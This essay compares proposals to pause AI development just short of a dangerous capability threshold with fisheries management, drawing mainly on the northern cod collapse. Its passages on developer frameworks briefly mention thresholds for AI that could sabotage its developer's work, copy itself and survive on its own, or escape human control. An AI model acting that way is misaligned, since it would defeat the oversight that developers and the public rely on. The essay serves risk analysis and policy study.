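# Stopping AI Development Before a Dangerous Capability Threshold of Uncertain Location: Lessons from Fisheries

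## The proposal to stop just short, and what it assumes

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build AI systems that become much more capable each year. Some people in and around these companies want to continue development for as long as it is safe and stop just before the systems become dangerous, although nobody knows where that point lies. Fisheries managers have worked on a similar problem for decades. They try to allow a large catch every year without driving a fish population below the size at which it can replace itself, but they can only estimate that size and the number of fish in the sea. Their methods and failures offer a way to check whether stopping AI development just short of danger is workable.

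### How developers build and test AI models

A large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts out as a predictor of text. In the first stage of its making, pretraining, developers run it over a very large collection of text and adjust its internal numbers, step by step, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next. They work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To see how well this has gone, they compute the pretraining loss on text that they kept out of the training:

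L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token, given the tokens before it. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens is about one half. The loss is also called log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes most other AI techniques as ways of harnessing what this one simple process produces.

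The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers use this stage to teach models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants.

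Scaling means making the training larger, above all by using more computation. According to Pachocki (2026) in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI committed to scaling around 2017, after several of its research projects had improved steadily with more computing power. Better algorithms have much the same effect as more chips, so researchers also use the term "effective compute", which counts a more efficient method as extra computation. Developers still cannot reliably predict what the next model will be able to do. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and he finds it increasingly difficult to say exactly how capable the models are.

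Developers therefore run capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. In one example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Many developers also write down in advance which abilities would be too dangerous. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds for severe risk, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A dangerous capability threshold, in this sense, is the level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless developers add to the present safeguards. Better safeguards raise the threshold, so a developer who stops short of it need not stop permanently.

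Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives two reasons to approach the threshold in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he fears that authoritarian powers will build it if his side does not. Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI systems, for instance by securing computer infrastructure before attackers reach it. Both men still want pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth, with or without a full halt. Amodei rejects a halt. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On this view, every month spent short of the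 threshold forgoes some of these benefits, so the best place to stop is as close to it as safety allows.

### How managers set a catch

A stock is a population of one species that managers treat as a unit, usually because its members breed mainly with each other. Spawning biomass is the total weight of the fish old enough to reproduce. Recruitment is the number of young fish that survive each year to join the part of the stock that boats can catch. Recruits and the growth of individual fish add to the stock, while natural deaths and fishing reduce it.

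Scientists express deaths from fishing as a rate called fishing mortality, or F. If fishing were the only cause of death, a fraction 1 − e^(−F) of the fish would die in a year, which is about 18% when F is 0.2 and about 63% when F is 1.

Nobody can count the fish directly, so scientists use catch records, research surveys and the ages of sampled fish to make a statistical estimate of how many there are and how fast boats are catching them. This estimate is called a stock assessment. Managers then limit the catch with a quota, or limit effort, for example by restricting the number of fishing days. Traditionally they negotiated the quota after each assessment. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Control Rules* recommends agreeing beforehand on a harvest control rule, a formula that turns the estimate into a permitted catch or fishing rate.

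Such rules depend on the difference between a target and a limit. The target is the stock size (or fishing rate) that managers would like to see on average, often the one that gives the largest lasting catch. Stocks normally drift above and below their targets. The limit reference point is the stock size that managers aim never to cross, because serious harm, typically a failure of recruitment, becomes likely beyond it. Managers therefore act before a stock reaches the limit. If the limit is 100,000 tonnes of spawning biomass and the rule cuts fishing once the estimate falls to 140,000, the 40,000-tonne difference is a buffer to absorb error and delay.

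In a fishery, the target is well away from the limit because the largest sustainable catch comes from a stock much larger than the size at which breeding fails. Fishers who overfish therefore start losing money before the stock collapses. A developer who believes that the benefits of AI keep growing up to the dangerous threshold has no such reason to stop earlier, and so sets a target very close to the limit.

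### The argument in six premises

The clearest recent version of the proposal is Pachocki's. In November 2026 he suggested "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. For a plan of this type to keep AI below the dangerous level, six things have to be true:

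1. The danger begins at a level that can be placed on some measurable scale.
2. A developer can tell how close its models are to that level.
3. The buffer is larger than the combined errors and delays.
4. Developers obey the stopping rule when the time comes.
5. The thing they cap really holds capability down.
6. Rivals stop too.

The plan needs all six assumptions to hold. If each were 90% likely and they were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If failures had a common cause, such as commercial pressure that weakens both the tests and the rule, the chance would be higher, but at most 90%.

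Pachocki himself cannot say where danger begins on the scale he proposes. He expects transformative new abilities once log-perplexity on OpenAI's measure reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He admits that he does not know what those abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Past experience is little help. When OpenAI published its models' losses, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

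The scale must also be suitable for measuring a buffer. Drawing a line only requires a scale that ranks models in order, but keeping a set distance from the line requires equal differences in score to represent equal differences in capability. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, the step from 9 to 10 is far larger than the step from 8 to 9, so a rule to stay "one point clear" would give very different margins at different places on the scale. Scores on AI tests may well have the same problem.

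Even on a good scale, a capability evaluation shows only what the testers got a model to do. Better prompting, tools or further training might bring out more. Because of this difference, called the elicitation gap, evaluations mostly err by underestimating the model.

A delay in stopping matters as much as an error in locating the threshold. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares a plan to halt near the threshold with driving towards a cliff and braking close to the edge. Even a driver who sees the edge perfectly may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. Pretraining progress has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A three-month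 delay between warning and halt now allows as much progress on this measure as a 21-month delay did before.

Whether developers would then obey the rule depends on people and institutions. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Westover expects so much pressure to continue development that outside auditors would approve dangerous models.

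A developer can also obey the rule without serving its purpose. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A cap on pretraining loss alone would not have prevented that gain. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that later training could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, but they still support the cap as one part of a wider regime.

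Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. Pachocki also wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. He signed the July 2026 open letter asking the US government to pace AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

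In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves, from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. The premises about the line, the developer's position and the buffer mostly concern risk evaluation, while those about obedience, the cap and rivals concern capability restraint.

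Reliable early warnings could make up for weak risk evaluation. Some systems fluctuate differently before they shift abruptly. For example, their swings may grow larger or take longer to die away. If AI development produced such a signal in time, a developer could stop without knowing where the threshold was, much as a driver in fog can stop on feeling a rumble strip. The signal wouldn't help if the developer ignored it or its rivals continued.

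### Not knowing the line, and not knowing one's position

The phrase "nobody knows how close we are" covers two kinds of ignorance. Suppose a developer's tests put a model at 80 on some scale of ability, and the developer's best guess is that danger starts at 100.

Suppose the threshold is known to be exactly 100, but a model's test score of 80 may be wrong by up to 30 points in either direction, with every value equally likely. The model's true level then lies anywhere from 50 to 110, and the chance that it has already passed the threshold is 10 in 60, or 17%. The chance is the same if the tests are perfect and the model is at exactly 80, but the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 70 to 130. If both uncertainties are present and independent, the chance is 2 in 9, or 22%.

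Better tests can remove the 17% risk that comes from uncertainty about the model's score, but not the 17% risk that comes from uncertainty about the threshold, because in that case the developer already knows the model's level precisely. To reduce the second risk, the developer has to learn more about what makes a model dangerous or stay further below the estimated threshold. If a developer faces both kinds of uncertainty, perfect tests would lower its risk only from 22% to 17%.

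In August 2026, OpenAI was unsure whether it had reached a threshold it had already defined. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, set a "Critical" level of cyber ability, and preliminary evidence showed only that an upcoming model, Astra, "may" meet it. Once OpenAI could no longer rule out that it had reached that level, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold, as *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes.

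The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, worries more about the line itself. He pictures someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the precipice is. In his view, slowing to 50 does not avert the danger, and the driver has to stop. Anthropic's first concrete step is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, which seems to him closer to slowing to 85.

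Fisheries managers face both uncertainties too, but they can learn about the line in a way that AI developers cannot. Many fish stocks, including the northern cod off Newfoundland, have fallen to a small fraction of their former size. Scientists have studied how recruitment changed as spawning biomass fell, and managers can base the limit for one stock partly on what happened to others. Aviation has a comparable record. Koessler and colleagues note that, under US rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) attributes limits like this to empirical data and well-understood failure modes, and cites the lack of historical data as one reason they are much harder to set for frontier AI. No one has observed a series of AI systems escaping human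 control and worked out how capable they were when it happened. Developers can study smaller accidents, such as the security incident shortly before OpenAI's August pause, but they would have to extrapolate from those to much larger events.

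## Where the dangerous level lies, and why nobody can say exactly

Developers need to define what they are measuring before they can stop short of a dangerous level. Companies and regulators mainly use three quantities: the computation that went into a model, the model's abilities, and the risk it poses.

A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to pick out models that need closer examination.

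A capability threshold describes something a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's example is giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testing for an ability is harder than counting the operations used in training, but the result is more closely related to harm.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a given harm. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. For AI, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Risk thresholds come closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably. A company also has a reason to produce a low estimate if it has to stay below a limit.

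Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and then test for those abilities. When they wrote in 2024, companies had described worrying abilities but did not appear to have said how much risk they would accept.

### What the published thresholds leave open

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic attaches no number to "significantly". A model that raised these people's chance of success from 5% to 10% would double it but add only five percentage points, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the model had crossed the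 threshold.

Anthropic defines its threshold for new kinds of weapons more precisely. To reach it, a model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. But no one can test this directly without developing such a weapon, so testers have to judge from harmless parts of the work.

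The threshold for automated AI research is the most quantitative. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects two years of ordinary AI progress in one year, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

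To apply this definition, Anthropic needs a measure of overall capability, which the policy does not specify, and an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. In its notes on the July revision, Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open "unprecedented new pathways" to it. A critique titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High level for cyberattacks vague. It also objects that this level requires a model to automate attacks, when a model might make human hackers far more dangerous well before that. For AI that improves itself, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the Critical level at a superhuman AI research scientist,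 or at model generations arriving five times as fast for several months. OpenAI does not precisely define a generation or say how many months "several" means.

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, puts the start of the danger at a different point, when AI makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. It recommends that the company pause at twice the 2020–23 pace unless strong protections are in place. The author thinks a tripling would probably require AI that can do more than three quarters of AI research tasks, but describes the note as rough.

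These speeds are further apart than they look. Suppose a company normally halves the computation needed for a given ability each year. After one year at double speed, it would need a quarter of the original computation. At triple speed it would need an eighth, and at five times the speed, one thirty-second. Anthropic, Forethought and OpenAI measure slightly different things, so their speeds are only roughly comparable, but all three are trying to mark the same danger.

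### Predicting an ability before training

A developer who wants to halt before a model gains an ability has to predict that gain, because testing the finished model can only show that it already has the ability.

Researchers can forecast pretraining loss well because it falls smoothly as training grows, but for a long time they could not forecast test scores well. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to the way multiple-choice tests work. The study followed answers from five families of models, from raw probabilities to final marks. On a set of science questions, the raw probability of the right answer rose reliably with computation (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared the right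 answer with the wrong options, and marking each answer simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

Scores are hard to forecast because a larger model may assign more probability to a particular wrong answer as well as to the right one. If the probability of the right answer triples from 2% to 6% while that of a wrong answer rises from 1% to 7%, the larger model gets wrong a question that the smaller one got right. To forecast the score, researchers would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

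By December 2025 forecasts had become much better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted test accuracy directly from training computation. Their formula is:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, corrected for guessing, C is the computation, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. More computation shrinks the right-hand side, which pushes Q towards 1. If a model gets 50% right and each tenfold increase in computation halves the right-hand side, a model with ten times the computation gets 71%, and one with a hundred times gets 84%.

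The formula, fitted to small models, predicted the test scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much training computation. Across twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the average error was about two percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on mathematical word problems.

This is good evidence that developers can forecast ordinary test scores some way ahead, at least when the training recipe stays the same, but weaker evidence that they can forecast dangerous abilities at the frontier. The largest models in the study used about 4 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/250 of the European threshold. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method can't forecast an ability that no model yet shows, because there are no usable scores to fit.

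Forecasting whether a model can carry out one specific kind of attack is also more like forecasting its performance on a single problem than its average over many. Krajewski and colleagues note that when OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on coding problems, the overall trend was smooth, but larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

Many attacks need a long series of steps to go right, so small errors in forecasting each step become larger errors in forecasting the whole attack. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps and a developer forecasts that a model will manage each one 90% of the time. The whole attack would then succeed about 35% of the time. If the true rate for each step is between 88% and 92%, the attack would succeed between about 28% and 43% of the time. Attackers can also retry failed steps, and defenders can block them, so even a perfect forecast of the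 model's skill would leave the amount of harm uncertain.

Events in 2026 fit this picture. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached the company's AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. OpenAI likewise based its warning about Critical cyber abilities on results it already had and on expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High.

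### How fisheries scientists choose a limit

Fisheries scientists have several established ways to choose a limit, and three of them give different answers for the same stock. A hypothetical stock, for example, has 150,000 tonnes of spawning biomass when nobody fishes it.

One method sets the limit at the smallest size from which the stock is known to have recovered. If it once fell to 40,000 tonnes and recovered, the limit is 40,000 tonnes. It might have recovered from 30,000, but nobody has seen it do so. The earlier recovery may have depended on a run of good years for young fish, in which case the stock might not recover from 40,000 again.

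Where the history is too short for that, managers often use a fixed fraction of the unfished size. Australia and New Zealand commonly use 20%, which gives 30,000 tonnes here. The fraction comes from experience with many stocks, and it may not suit this one.

With enough data, scientists can fit a curve to past spawning biomass and recruitment. A common form, named after the British scientists Ray Beverton and Sidney Holt, would look like this for the invented stock:

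R = 200 × S / (50 + S)

S is spawning biomass in thousands of tonnes and R is recruitment in millions of young fish. In a very large stock, recruitment approaches 200 million. At 50,000 tonnes it is half that, and some managers set the limit there. Scientists in the north-east Atlantic often fit two straight lines instead, one rising and one flat, and set the limit where they meet.

The curve works best when the data include years in which the stock was small and recruitment suffered. AI developers have no such record, but they could copy the first method by setting the limit at the most capable model used so far without disaster. Such a rule is workable for fisheries managers because they can keep a stock within sizes it has had before, but a developer who followed it could never build a more capable model.

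### Whether "just short" means anything

How much it matters to stop just short of the threshold depends on how danger grows near it. A fish stock can have a sharp threshold if it shows depensation, meaning that each fish reproduces less successfully on average when the stock is small.

Usually the opposite happens. When there are fewer fish, each has more food and less competition, so it leaves more surviving young. On the curve above, a thousand tonnes of spawners produces 2 million recruits when the stock is at 50,000 tonnes and 3.3 million when it is at 10,000. With depensation this advantage reverses at small sizes, perhaps because spawners struggle to find each other or predators eat a larger share of the young. A simple version squares the stock size:

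R = 200 × S² / (50² + S²)

Each thousand tonnes of spawners produces 2 million recruits when the stock is at 50,000 tonnes, but only about 0.8 million when it is at 10,000. If replacing those thousand tonnes takes 1 million recruits, a stock below about 13,400 tonnes shrinks even without fishing. A manager who stops fishing at 14,000 tonnes therefore saves the stock, but waiting until 13,000 tonnes is too late.

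Fisheries scientists have found few clear cases of depensation. In a 1995 paper in *Science*, Ransom Myers and colleagues examined 128 stocks and found significant depensation in three. Their result applies only to the stock sizes in their data, and depensation could still occur at smaller sizes.

The closest AI equivalent is automated research. If AI speeds up the work that produces better AI, growth could feed on itself, much as decline does in a depensatory stock. Anthropic wants its research threshold to mark the start of this process, so it decided in July 2026 that the threshold is not met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, since progress might then continue at the same rate. Nobody knows how abruptly such a loop would start. Forethought admits that its warning, which comes when progress reaches double speed, would be too late if progress jumped almost at once to triple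 speed. It therefore also wants companies to test how many research tasks a model can do alone.

Help for inexperienced attackers probably grows more like a slope. Each improvement lets a few more people succeed, and no point is special. Stopping "just short" then means stopping just short of a risk that somebody has decided to accept. The choice can be wide. In the British nuclear limits, the unacceptable risk is a hundred times the broadly acceptable one. A small overshoot does only a little extra harm, so the exact stopping point matters less, but going on is also easy to justify because each further step adds only a little more.

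The dangerous level can also move. Suppose a developer stops at 90 on some scale when the dangerous level is 100, and better attack tools then lower that level by four points a year. After two and a half years the model is at the dangerous level, although nobody has trained it further. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't take them back. Better defences would raise the level. Fisheries have a similar problem when the sea changes. Snow crab in the Bering Sea, for example, collapsed after a marine heatwave.

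One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that might sabotage its developer's work. Whether a model crosses it depends on the model's abilities, how heavily people rely on it, and how much sensitive material it can reach. A company could therefore cross the threshold by relying more on an existing model or giving it more access.

### When the line moves and the stock does not

Sometimes only the estimate of the dangerous level changes. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, after the stock had collapsed. Fisheries and Oceans Canada later set the limit at the average spawning biomass of the 1980s, the last period when the stock had produced reasonable numbers of young. In 2021 it estimated the stock at about 411,000 tonnes, or 52% of the limit, which implies a limit of about 790,000 tonnes. That put the cod deep in the "critical zone" below the limit, where Canadian policy is to keep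 catches as low as possible.

In 2023 the department's scientists extended the start of their model from 1983 back to 1954. With three more decades of data, they set a much lower limit, which put the stock in the "cautious zone" above it. If the stock's size was unchanged, the limit must have been cut by at least 48%. Under the revised model, the cod had been out of the critical zone since 2016. In June 2024 the government ended the moratorium and allowed a catch of 18,000 tonnes.

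The longer record was a good reason to revise the limit, and the new limit may well be more accurate. But if it is right, a manager who aimed to stay just above the old limit would have been wrong by hundreds of thousands of tonnes. A buffer that covered only errors in counting the fish would not have allowed for an error in the limit itself.

Anthropic has revised its thresholds too. In October 2024 it downgraded its threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive on its own to a "checkpoint", because it no longer thought this ability, at the level it had first considered, called for stronger safeguards. It revised its threshold for AI research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for new weapons in May 2026.

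The wording of the research threshold matters because Anthropic is now close to it. In August 2026 the company estimated that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the company's unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR treats the threshold as an early warning, so crossing it does not necessarily mean that the danger has begun.

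*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's wider estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. That range runs from well below Anthropic's line to Forethought's danger level.

On 9 November, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The next day, it declared in a stock market filing that the company had met it, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the policy covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. Outsiders have little evidence to check these judgments against. Canada publishes the assessments behind its cod limit, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in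 October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

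## Measuring how close the limit is

Canada managed northern cod, the stock off Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland, with a cautious target, annual research surveys and a large scientific staff, but still lost the fishery. For much of the 1980s its scientists believed the stock was about twice as large as it was, so managers did not know how close they were to the limit and could make little use of it.

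### Northern cod from 1977 to 1992

Foreign trawlers had fished the stock hard in the 1960s, and the catch peaked at about 810,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and aimed for a fishing mortality of about 0.2, which removes roughly 18% of the fish each year. Fisheries scientists call this rate F0.1, the point at which a little extra fishing adds only a tenth as much to the catch from each young fish as it would in an unfished stock. F0.1 is lower than the rate that gives the largest catch per young fish, so the target already included some caution.

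The stock grew at first, and the annual quota rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984. It was still 266,000 in 1988. Forecasts of catches well over 300,000 tonnes encouraged companies to invest in boats and processing plants. *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) describes two ways in which such errors lead to overfishing. Optimistic long-term forecasts encourage too large a fleet, and optimistic estimates of the current stock lead directly to quotas that are too high.

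In early 1989, government scientists advised that fishing at the target rate would allow a catch of only 125,000 tonnes that year. The catch at a fixed rate is proportional to the stock, so they had in effect cut their estimate of the stock by about half. The government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes. A year later, an independent panel under Leslie Harris, president of Memorial University in Newfoundland, concluded that fishing mortality had been around 0.45, more than twice the target.

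A stock half the expected size would produce almost exactly that rate. The old quota of 266,000 tonnes is 18% of a fishable stock of about 1.5 million tonnes. If the stock is only about 740,000 tonnes, the same quota is 36% of it, which corresponds to a fishing mortality of about 0.45. Ignoring natural deaths, 37 of every 100 fish survive five years of fishing at a rate of 0.2, but only about 11 survive at a rate of 0.45. Northern cod do not breed until they are about six years old, so boats caught many of them before they had bred.

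The government lowered the quota slowly, to just under 200,000 tonnes in 1990 and 190,000 in 1991. In February 1992 it cut that year's quota from 185,000 tonnes to 120,000, and on 2 July it closed the fishery, putting about 30,000 people out of work. By then the spawning biomass was more than 90% below its early 1960s level. Reconstructions that treat natural mortality as constant put fishing mortality above 1 in the last years before the closure.

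A fixed quota in tonnes speeds up a decline that has already begun, because it takes a larger share of the stock as the stock shrinks. A catch of 200,000 tonnes is 20% of a stock of a million tonnes, but 40% of a stock of half a million. In *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, Ransom Myers, Jeffrey Hutchings and Nicholas Barrowman examined 20 cod stocks and found that fishing mortality rose as the populations collapsed.

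### High catch rates from a shrinking stock

The scientists had two main measures of how many cod there were. A research vessel trawled at randomly chosen positions each autumn, and commercial trawlers reported how much they caught per hour. During the 1980s the trawlers' catch rates rose much more steeply than the survey results, and the scientists gave weight to both in their assessments.

Catch rates can stay high while a stock shrinks, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability. It happens because trawler crews seek out schools of fish rather than fishing at random. Suppose a stock consists of 100 schools, and a crew needs one hour to find a school and nine hours to fill the hold from it. If 80 of the schools disappear, finding one takes five hours, but filling the hold still takes nine. The trip lasts 14 hours instead of 10, so the catch per hour falls by only 29% while the stock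 falls by 80%. If better sonar and nets also make the crew 40% faster, the catch rate doesn't fall at all.

Scientists often describe this with a simple formula:

U = q × N^β

In the equation U = qN^β, U is the catch per hour, N is the number of fish, and q depends on the boats and their gear. If β is 1, the catch rate falls in proportion to the stock, and if it is below 1, the catch rate is hyperstable, meaning it falls more slowly than the stock. In 2001 Shelton Harley, Ransom Myers and Alistair Dunn compared catch rates with survey results for many stocks and found that β was typically around 0.7. At that value, a stock that has lost 90% of its fish still gives 20% of its former catch rate, so anyone who assumes that catch rate is proportional to stock size would think the stock is twice its true size.

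Northern cod were an extreme case. As their numbers fell, the remaining fish gathered in dense concentrations offshore. George Rose and David Kulka showed in 1999 that the trawlers' catch rates had increased as the stock declined. Inshore fishers used traps and nets near the coast and could not follow the cod, and their catches had fallen. In 1986 their association commissioned a review that accused the government of overestimating the stock.

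Walters and Maguire concluded that commercial catch rates are a dangerous guide to abundance and that governments should keep paying for surveys. Peter Shelton's *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* (2005) objects that people have drawn some of the supposed lessons of northern cod, including this one, without checking them against the data. Surveys were also imperfect. A single haul through a dense school can distort a year's result, and the 1986 result was unusually high.

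### Estimates that shrink in hindsight

Scientists call it retrospective bias when later assessments repeatedly lower the estimates for earlier years. The bias is related to how they count fish still in the sea.

Once all the cod born in one year have died, scientists can work out how many there were by adding up the number caught at each age and allowing for natural deaths. While most of the fish are still alive, scientists have to estimate what share of them boats are taking.

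Suppose boats catch 18 million of these fish in a year, and scientists infer from high catch rates that this is 18% of the total. They conclude there were 100 million. If the boats really took 36%, there were only 50 million. With the same fishing rate and no natural deaths, the next year's catch is 11.5 million instead of the expected 14.8 million, and the following year's is 7.4 million instead of 12.1 million. The scientists then lower their estimate for the first year, but managers have already used the original estimate to set quotas. If crews fish harder to fill those quotas, the catch falls more slowly and the mistake takes longer to notice.

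The cause of the error usually persists, so the next estimate is likely to be too high as well, which does more harm than errors that are equally likely in either direction. Catch rates that stay high while the stock shrinks, unreported discards of young fish, or a rise in natural deaths can inflate the newest estimate every year, even as scientists correct the old ones.

### The case for cold water

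Some researchers blame the environment for much of the collapse. The Resilience Alliance, a research network, describes the cold period off Newfoundland from 1984 to 1998 as the longest and most severe between 1950 and 2002. Cold water slowed the growth of cod and reduced the number of young fish joining the stock. The stock had survived earlier cold spells, but by the 1980s decades of fishing had removed many of the large old females, which lay the most eggs. Capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, also collapsed around 1991. Research surveys recorded a steep fall in offshore cod even after Canada closed the commercial fishery in 1992.

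Hutchings and Myers rejected the environmental explanation in 1994 and attributed the collapse entirely to overfishing. Three years later, in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman tested whether fewer young fish than in earlier years had survived to supply the spawning stock in six Canadian cod populations. They found no difference, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a 20% drop. This is strong evidence against a drop in the survival of young fish, but it doesn't rule out that older fish died of something other than fishing.

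Government assessors had concluded that natural deaths had risen, but their analysis treated the survey's errors for fish of different ages as independent. A survey that misses a large school misses fish of many ages at once, so such an analysis can make one bad survey look like a mass death. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, allowed for this and found that the data did not support a rise in natural deaths. But an assessment model that Cadigan published in 2016, which let natural mortality vary from year to year, estimated a sharp rise in the early 1990s.

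Most likely, overfishing had already depleted the stock and bad conditions made the final fall worse. If so, a correct count in 1988 would have helped a great deal but might not have been enough, because the catch the stock could sustain was also falling. The assessors would have been slow to notice this because they assumed a constant rate of natural deaths.

### Bias across 230 stocks

Northern cod might have been an unlucky case. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) looked for the same error in 986 assessments of 230 stocks. They compared each older assessment's estimate of stock size in its final year, which managers would have used at the time, with the most recent assessment's estimate for that same year. The most recent estimate can also be wrong, but it draws on more years of data and should be closer to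 the true stock size on average.

The older assessments had overestimated stocks by 11.5% on average, relative to each stock's historical maximum. They were too high for 152 stocks and too low for 77. Half of the individual estimates were either more than 10% too low or more than 32% too high, and 8.5% were more than double the later figure. Estimates for the same year typically differed by a factor of 1.4 between assessments. For Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska, which was typical in this respect, the differences were much larger than the uncertainty stated in individual assessments.

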